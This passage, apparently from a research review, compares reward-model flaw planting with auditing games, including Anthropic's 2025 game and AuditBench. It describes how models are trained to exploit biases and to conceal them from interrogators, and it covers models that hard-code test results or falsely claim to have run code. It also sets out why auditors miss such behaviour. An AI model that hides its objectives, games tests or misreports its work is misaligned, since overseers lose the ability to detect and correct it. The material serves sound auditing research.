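| Type of answer | Number | Effect of the two flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with a list | 90 | −0.25 |
| Long, without a list | 10 | +1 |
| Short, with a list | 10 | −1.25 |
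| Short, without a list | 90 | 0 |

Long answers have an average effect of (90 × −0.25 + 10 × 1) / 100, or −0.125. Short answers average (10 × −1.25) / 100, which is also −0.125. The auditor would conclude that length makes no difference. The list penalty would still be visible, but would appear to be 0.45 points instead of 1.25.

A policy trained on this reward model could still exploit the length bonus. Long answers without lists score a point more than short ones without lists, so training would push the policy towards long paragraphs. To find the bonus, the auditor has to lengthen answers without changing their format. Asking a language model to expand an answer might not be enough, because the model could add a list too.

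Flaws can also reinforce each other. *Debugging the Undebuggable* (2025) describes how bugs in the same software can mask each other or combine to cause new failures. Suppose a good answer scores 1 point more than a bad one. A 0.6-point bonus for either confident wording or flattery wouldn't change which answer wins, but if the bad answer gets both bonuses, it wins by 0.2. An auditor who tests one feature at a time and looks only at which answer wins would find neither flaw.

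These interactions matter for the order in which experimenters plant flaws. Planting a single flaw tests what an auditor can find under simple conditions. Planting two flaws that affect many of the same answers, such as length and list biases, tests whether the auditor can tell them apart.

### Two defects in one record

An auditor may also miss a flaw because another one draws attention away from it. Weicheng Xue tested this in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* by having two language models, deepseek-v4-pro and glm-5, audit 100 records of what AI agents had done. Sixty records came from simulated trading, a first set of 30 with deepseek-v4-pro as the agent and a second set of 30 with glm-5. The other 40 were logs of an invented agent that used software tools.

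Xue made three versions of each record, with zero, one and two defects. In one trading example, a rule limited any single investment to 35% of the portfolio. If the agent requested more, the system had to cut the amount and record the cut. In the version with one defect, the agent requested 56% and the system approved it without a cut. The version with two defects was the same except that the agent requested 28%. The approved 56% was still over the limit, and it also differed from the request without a recorded change, which broke a second rule.

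The auditors received a list of the rules. They were told that a record might contain zero, one or several defects, and were asked to report one finding per broken rule. Each auditor examined all 300 versions once. The table shows how often they reported the original defect, here the breach of the limit, with and without the second defect.

| Auditor | Records | One defect | Two defects | Change (percentage points) |
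|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | Tool use (40) | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Trading, first set (30) | 90% | 73% | −17 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Trading, second set (30) | 97% | 70% | −27 |
| glm-5 | Tool use (40) | 100% | 48% | −53 |
| glm-5 | Trading, first set (30) | 83% | 43% | −40 |
| glm-5 | Trading, second set (30) | 43% | 17% | −27 |

Detection fell in five of the six rows, and the median fall was 26.7 points. Three of the falls were statistically significant after correction for six comparisons: deepseek-v4-pro on the second trading set, and glm-5 on tool use and on the first trading set.

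The second defect didn't cancel the first, since the approved amount was over the limit in both versions. Of the 100 records with two defects, glm-5 named only the new defect in 62, only the original in 14, both in 23 and neither in one. Finding one defect seems to have made it less likely to report the other.

deepseek-v4-pro had the better detection rate but also raised far more false alarms than glm-5. On records with two defects, it reported both in 78 of 100 cases, but added other findings in 57 of those 78. It reported at least one problem in 98 of the 100 records without defects, compared with 45 for glm-5. About 15% of deepseek-v4-pro's findings were correct, compared with about 20% of glm-5's. Across all 300 record versions, deepseek-v4-pro gave a completely correct list 29 times and glm-5 did so 108 times, mostly by reporting nothing on records without defects.

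An earlier version of the experiment had an error in its answer key. Changing the agent's request broke a second rule, as in the example above, but the key listed only one defect, so an auditor who reported the other was penalized for a correct finding. Xue had interpreted the missed defects as a sign that auditors preferred an innocent explanation, but withdrew that interpretation after the "innocent explanation" turned out to be a real defect. The old instructions had also told auditors to expect a single altered record or defect, which may have encouraged them to stop early.

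Correcting the key removed the unfair penalties, but detection still fell. For the new experiment, Xue had two separately written programs check every rule and kept a record only if the broken rules matched the key exactly. Checking flawed copies of a reward model for side effects serves the same purpose.

Xue also used the old trading records to test whether better instructions would help. When the instructions named the rule that the original defect broke, detection in records with two defects rose from 30% to 83% for deepseek-v4-pro and from 32% to 93% for glm-5. A general instruction to work step by step clearly helped only glm-5, whose detection rate rose to 62%. An auditor who knows which flaw to look for is thus much less easily distracted, but in a real audit nobody can give instructions that name unknown flaws.

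The experiment covers two auditors and one pair of defects, which always occurred at the same step. Unrelated defects might distract less, and a reward model is very different from a short log with written rules. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a detection rate measured with one flaw will hold when there are more. A reward model already has flaws besides the planted ones, so the test is never completely free of distraction. An experimenter could use Xue's design to measure the effect by planting zero, one and two flaws in copies of the same reward model.

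### A direct test of coupling

The most convincing evidence would come from ranking several audits by how many planted flaws they find and again by how many real flaws they find, then comparing the rankings.

The experimenter would run each audit on copies with planted flaws and on several untouched reward models, then seal the reports. The list of real flaws should come from later work by people who had no part in the audits. If the list came from the audits themselves, an audit could rank higher just by adding more flaws to it. Flaws discovered because a policy exploited them, like ChatGPT's goblins, are especially useful because no audit method selected them. Other researchers' findings can go on the list once someone has confirmed their effect on new prompts. If an auditor is a language model, its training data must not include these findings.

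Suppose five audits produce these results:

| Audit | Planted flaws found (of 40) | Rank | Real flaws found (of 15) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 25 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 19 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. With d as the difference between an audit's two ranks and k as the number of audits, it is

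1 − 6 · Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

Here Σd² is 4 and k is 5, so the correlation is 0.8. With only five audits, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 7% of the time. With ten audits, a correlation of about 0.65 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison with every audit on the same budget, to see how much of the agreement comes from differences in effort.

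Agreement between the rankings would support using planted flaws to choose an audit, but not to estimate how many real flaws remain. Audit A found 85% of the planted flaws but only 8 of the 15 listed real ones (53%). Under error seeding, the estimated total number of real flaws would be 8 divided by 0.85, or about nine, which is fewer than the 15 already listed.

The same data could be used to compare individual flaws. If audits A, B and C find both a planted flaw and a real one, while D and E miss both, the two flaws are about equally hard to find and may call for similar methods. Five audits allow only 32 patterns of hits and misses, so some flaws would match by chance. Repeating the audits would make the matches more informative. Chen and colleagues propose a probabilistic version of coupling for software, which would suit auditors whose results vary from run to run.

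The experimenter could then drop operators whose flaws never resemble real ones in this way, as Gay and Salahirad suggest for software. Before dropping any, the experimenter should plant flaws by more than one method, because in language models an auditor's success can depend on how the hidden behaviour was trained in. If the rankings agreed for length and formatting flaws but not for diffuse preferences, developers could use planted flaws to choose an audit for length and formatting, but would need other evidence to choose one for diffuse preferences.

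## Auditing games with deliberately misaligned language models

In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to behave in some unwanted way and then trains it not to admit this. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed to study diseases. Investigators then examine the model and try to name the behaviour without having been told what it is. As with flaws planted in reward models, the organisers know the right answer and can grade the investigators. Researchers have graded thousands of audits this way, so games provide much more evidence than reward-model audits about how planting a problem can go wrong.

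### The 2025 game

Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe it in the account of their replication. The organisers trained a language model on fictional documents about 52 biases that reward models across the AI industry supposedly share. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate even where it doesn't belong, answers that give the population of every country they mention, and answers that end by recommending a film. The organisers then trained the language model to write answers with these features and to hide the reason.

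One of the invented biases was a very low score for any answer that blames a model's habits on flaws in its training, so concealment was part of the objective.

Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective, according to the AuditBench paper by Sheshadri and colleagues. The 95% Wilson interval for that success rate is about 30% to 95%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on a different behaviour.

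Although the story was about reward models, the teams audited a policy and searched its answers for odd habits. They also had to find the single aim behind dozens of these habits, which was to please reward models. An auditor who reported only that the policy put chocolate in recipes and gave out-of-place film recommendations would have missed that aim.

### The replication on an open model

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and released the result. The training had three steps:

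1. They trained the model on the original documents about the 52 biases.
2. They had it answer ordinary prompts several times, under instructions that encouraged the biases to varying degrees. For each prompt, they paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest, and trained the model to prefer the first kind.
3. They had another language model interrogate it, collected pairs of replies in which one revealed the objective and the other concealed it, and trained the model to prefer concealment.

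The second step left out every example to which any of five chosen biases applied. The model had read about these five but never practised them, yet this step still made it exploit them more often in a test with 100 prompts per bias. This suggests that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour, not just what it had practised. A version trained only to imitate biased answers, without the comparisons, generalised less well.

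After the third step, the model almost never confessed under interrogation, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply had exposed the biases in 1.2% of samples from Anthropic's original model, and having it continue a text that describes "the assistant" in the third person had exposed them in 11.4%. Both methods also worked on the new model before the concealment training, but they almost never worked afterwards.

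The team drew 100 samples with each method. A method that succeeds on 1.2% of samples would find nothing in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so only the failure of the third-person method clearly shows a difference between the two models. That difference is large, even though both models had the same hidden objective and went through the same three training stages.

Because the model is public, other researchers can test new methods on it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) added a small set of weights that stay off while the model answers, then switch on to review the answer honestly. Half of the test answers exploited an invented bias and half were clean. The best version flagged 96.6% of the biased answers and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model given the same task flagged 46.1% of the biased answers and 1.7% of the clean ones,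 and the audited model without the added weights flagged none. The reviews often named the particular bias. These results are strong evidence that the method recognises individual bad answers, but the experiment doesn't test whether an investigator who starts with no suspicion would work out the model's objective.

### AuditBench

Auditing a single model can't show which kinds of behaviour an auditor tends to miss. AuditBench, also led by Abhay Sheshadri, has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each plays PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer, while others are narrow. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third puts coded messages about AI welfare into text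 that seems likely to become training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 fictional documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The team also trained the models to conceal their behaviours in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated interrogation transcripts from which a language model had edited out the confessions. In Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), it also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of concealing them, the team produced 56 models.

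Concealment training made the models confess much less often. In a summary published in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, without this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After concealment training with KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one additional tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted up to ten guesses, and a second language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times on each model in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits. The table shows the overall success rates for some of the set-ups.

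| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues many pieces of raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The model continues many answers whose first words are already fixed | 51.6% |
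| Any of these three without a helper | The agent writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | The agent reads about conversations that an automated auditor had with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A change to the model's activations is meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once. It explains almost all of the gain, since the same three tools did not help an agent that had to write its own inputs.

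The model's training affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with SFT concealment, and in 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations with KTO. On the KTO models, which were the hardest type to audit, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

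### Evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs, and a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the output was evidence of it. Several tools produced good evidence in this test but did not help the agent, a mismatch the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that agents neglect their tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill the model's answers, they often supplied first words the model would probably have chosen anyway, so the answers revealed nothing new.

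Tools can also distract the agent, because models under honesty steering often admit to faults they don't have, and the agent then follows false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, with mixed results. They found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

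Finally, an agent may see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that analyses activations pointed to programming contests, and agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

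A developer could easily misread a low success rate. If the tool never surfaced the evidence, the audit needs a better tool, but if the agent saw the evidence but misread it, a more capable agent might succeed with the same tool.

### Hidden behaviours that barely appear

An auditor can't be blamed for missing a behaviour that the model hardly ever shows. AuditBench tested each of its 56 models in 50 scenarios, and all of them showed their trained behaviour more often than the Llama model without that training. This is a weak test, because even a small increase is enough to pass.

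Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a higher bar for models before testing. A model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of answers to prompts designed to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of the model without the behaviour, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Of the 13 AuditBench models, 7 passed. Those that failed included the models meant to flatter, to favour Russia and to promote themselves.

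The check covered smaller versions of the AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B and trained with KTO on conversations. It shows that the same training recipe can produce a convincing hidden behaviour in one case and a very faint one in another. It doesn't show that the success rates above are wrong, because those come from the Llama versions. A model can also fail the check because the ordinary model shows the same behaviour nearly as often, which may be a particular problem for flattery.

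Training can accidentally plant a second problem. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of earlier audits, they found that many KTO models continued past the end of their answer and invented a reply from the user. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers with invented user replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

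### Hidden behaviours that give themselves away

The opposite problem is that a model can be easy to audit because of how it was made. Organisers usually train model organisms on a large amount of text about one subject, which leaves traces that a naturally arising flaw might not.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of finetuning in 33 such models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They used standard tools to translate these averages into words. The words were often related to the hidden behaviour, even though the texts were not. For a model that had learned to love cats by training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty".

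An agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the results did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Training on a single subject probably leaves traces because the model can predict all the training texts slightly better by keeping that subject permanently active.

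Some traces are visible without looking inside the model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, reports on 18,584 completions from AuditBench's Qwen models that were trained on documents. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus when the prompt had mentioned neither. In a sample of 300 completions that did so, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those presented the hidden behaviour as documented fact. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour, so an auditor who read 100 completions would almost certainly see it.

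An AuditBench author replied that the main results used the Llama versions, which Arcadia Alignment had not tested for leaks. Still, AuditBench's highest-scoring tool has the model continue raw text, and half of the models learned their behaviour from raw text. In another reply to the note, independent researchers reported that an agent with a tool that searches for leaked training text found the hidden behaviour 73% of the time, more often than with any tool in the AuditBench paper.

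Minder and colleagues suggest mixing unrelated text into the training data. In their experiments this greatly weakened the traces, though in some models it also weakened the planted beliefs. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found the remedy unreliable when they tested it with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder for the oracle to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

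Their main experiment tested how much the training recipe matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They used seven recipes to instil three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, within six percentage points in nearly all cases. The behaviour was still far easier to read in some models than in others, and the ranking of the recipes differed between behaviours. Shuffling the training data made little difference.

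The oracle did worst on fresh models trained to imitate the answers of an existing model organism from a different family. It identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on these imitators, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. Imitators are never trained on documents about the behaviour, which may be why they carry fewer traces of it.

Szablewski and colleagues also point out that AuditBench didn't match the strength of the behaviour across its training types. Part of the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% could therefore come from differences in how often the models show their behaviour.

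### The two methods compared

| | Planted flaws in reward models | Auditing games |
|---|---|---|
| Object audited | A model that scores answers | A language model that writes answers |
| Active concealment | None, unless the experimenter designs the flaw to evade tests | Usually trained in, and often very effective |
| Number and variety | Any number of narrow preferences; broad ones need retraining | One objective in the 2025 game, 14 behaviours in AuditBench, including loyalties and habits that develop during a conversation |
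| Exactness of the answer key | Exact for a wrapper, measured for other methods | A short description that the model may follow weakly or inconsistently |
| Clean controls | Easy to make, since the original model can serve as one | Possible, but need their own training; AuditBench's agent audited none |
| Repeatability | High with automated auditors; people need new flaws each time | The same, and each new behaviour takes further training |
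| Cost | Almost nothing for a wrapper, one training run for altered data | At least one training run per model, plus skilled people if the auditors are human |

Games with human investigators are especially hard to repeat, because the investigators can't take part again once they know the answer. Automated agents remove this limit, so AuditBench could run the same audit 16 times. Kane and colleagues trained ten small models for another experiment in about 33 hours on one graphics processor. Training models with 70 billion parameters takes far more computing power.

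The difference in the answer key affects how to interpret an auditor's failure to find the flaw. If a wrapper rewards a feature, an auditor who tests that feature will see the effect every time. But a language model with a hidden loyalty may answer several well-chosen questions without showing it, which gives the auditor good reason to drop the correct hypothesis.

### AuditBench as a mutation test

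In mutation-testing terms, each AuditBench model is a mutant and each combination of a behaviour with a training recipe is an operator. A tool's overall score depends heavily on the mix of operators. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two types of model trained on documents. Since its overall rate was 58.0% and the four types are equally common, it must have averaged about 31% on the two types trained on conversations. The tool would therefore have looked almost sufficient on a benchmark of only document-trained models, and weak on one of only conversation-trained models.

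Easily found behaviours raise the score here, as easy mutants do in software. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in ordinary conversation, and the agent finds them reliably with chat alone. If it finds each as often as it finds the concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, these four behaviours would contribute about 27 of the 35.5 percentage points, and the other ten would average only about 12%. Many of the easy models are also redundant for comparing tools, much like subsumed mutants, because almost any auditor finds them.

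Models that barely show their behaviour are like equivalent mutants in mutation testing, except that the behaviour is real and a patient auditor could find it. Kane and colleagues set in advance their criteria for excluding such models.

Leaky models let an auditor identify a hidden behaviour from remnants of the training text without ever seeing the behaviour, and software testing has no close counterpart to this. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers is a borderline case. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated different users and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The agent confirmed the behaviour properly, but the clue came from the training data, and a bias that arose in some other way might not have left such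 a clue.

### What each method could borrow

AuditBench's most useful idea for reward-model tests is to plant the same behaviour in several ways. An experimenter could give one reward model the "Certainly" bonus through a wrapper, a second through altered comparisons and a third through an edited score head, all at the same measured strength. If an auditor found only the bonus in the model with the edited score head, it probably succeeded by detecting traces of the editing. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest repeating this for several flaws, because the easiest planting method for one may not be the easiest for another.

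Like AuditBench, reward-model tests could also assess an auditor's evidence separately from its conclusions. A judge given a description of the flaw would read the log of queries and scores and decide whether they are evidence of it.

Drawing on the 2025 game, an experimenter could plant a more ambitious flaw, in which many small preferences share a cause. For example, a reward model could favour whatever keeps users talking, such as open questions, flattery and promises of more to come. The experimenter could leave some of these features out of the altered training data and check whether the model rewards them anyway. A good auditor would predict the omitted features too.

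Concealment is less worth copying. A wrapper could withhold its bonus whenever two nearly identical answers arrive in a row, which would defeat an auditor who tests one feature at a time. But there is no obvious reason why training on ordinary comparisons would produce a reward model that hides its flaws, so such a test would mainly measure how well auditors handle sabotage.

Auditing games most need clean controls, meaning models without a planted flaw. AuditBench told its agent that every model had a hidden behaviour, and every model did, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a normal model. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and paired each with a control that behaved well throughout. Ten techniques for eliciting confessions produced them at indistinguishable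 rates in the flawed models and the controls. Without the controls, some of those confessions would have looked like successful detections.

Auditing games could also plant each behaviour at several strengths, as experimenters can with bonuses in a reward model. Szablewski and colleagues matched strengths within each behaviour but didn't vary them. Strength is harder to set in a language model than in a wrapper around a reward model. The nearest equivalent to a wrapper is a hidden instruction, but the team's models with hidden instructions showed the behaviour in up to 12.5% of answers where it wasn't supposed to appear, compared with at most 1% for the trained models.

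Each method relies on a version of the coupling hypothesis, so both need tests on problems that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues, for example, train a limited share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model picks it up. Their method distinguished the ordinary Qwen model from all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check.

The researchers then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the weights produced 64% of the level of false claims that full training did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in this model. The method also identified the tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress in long conversations. These are only two natural behaviours, and the researchers already knew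 about both, so the result supports using the method to check a suspicion but not to discover an unknown problem.
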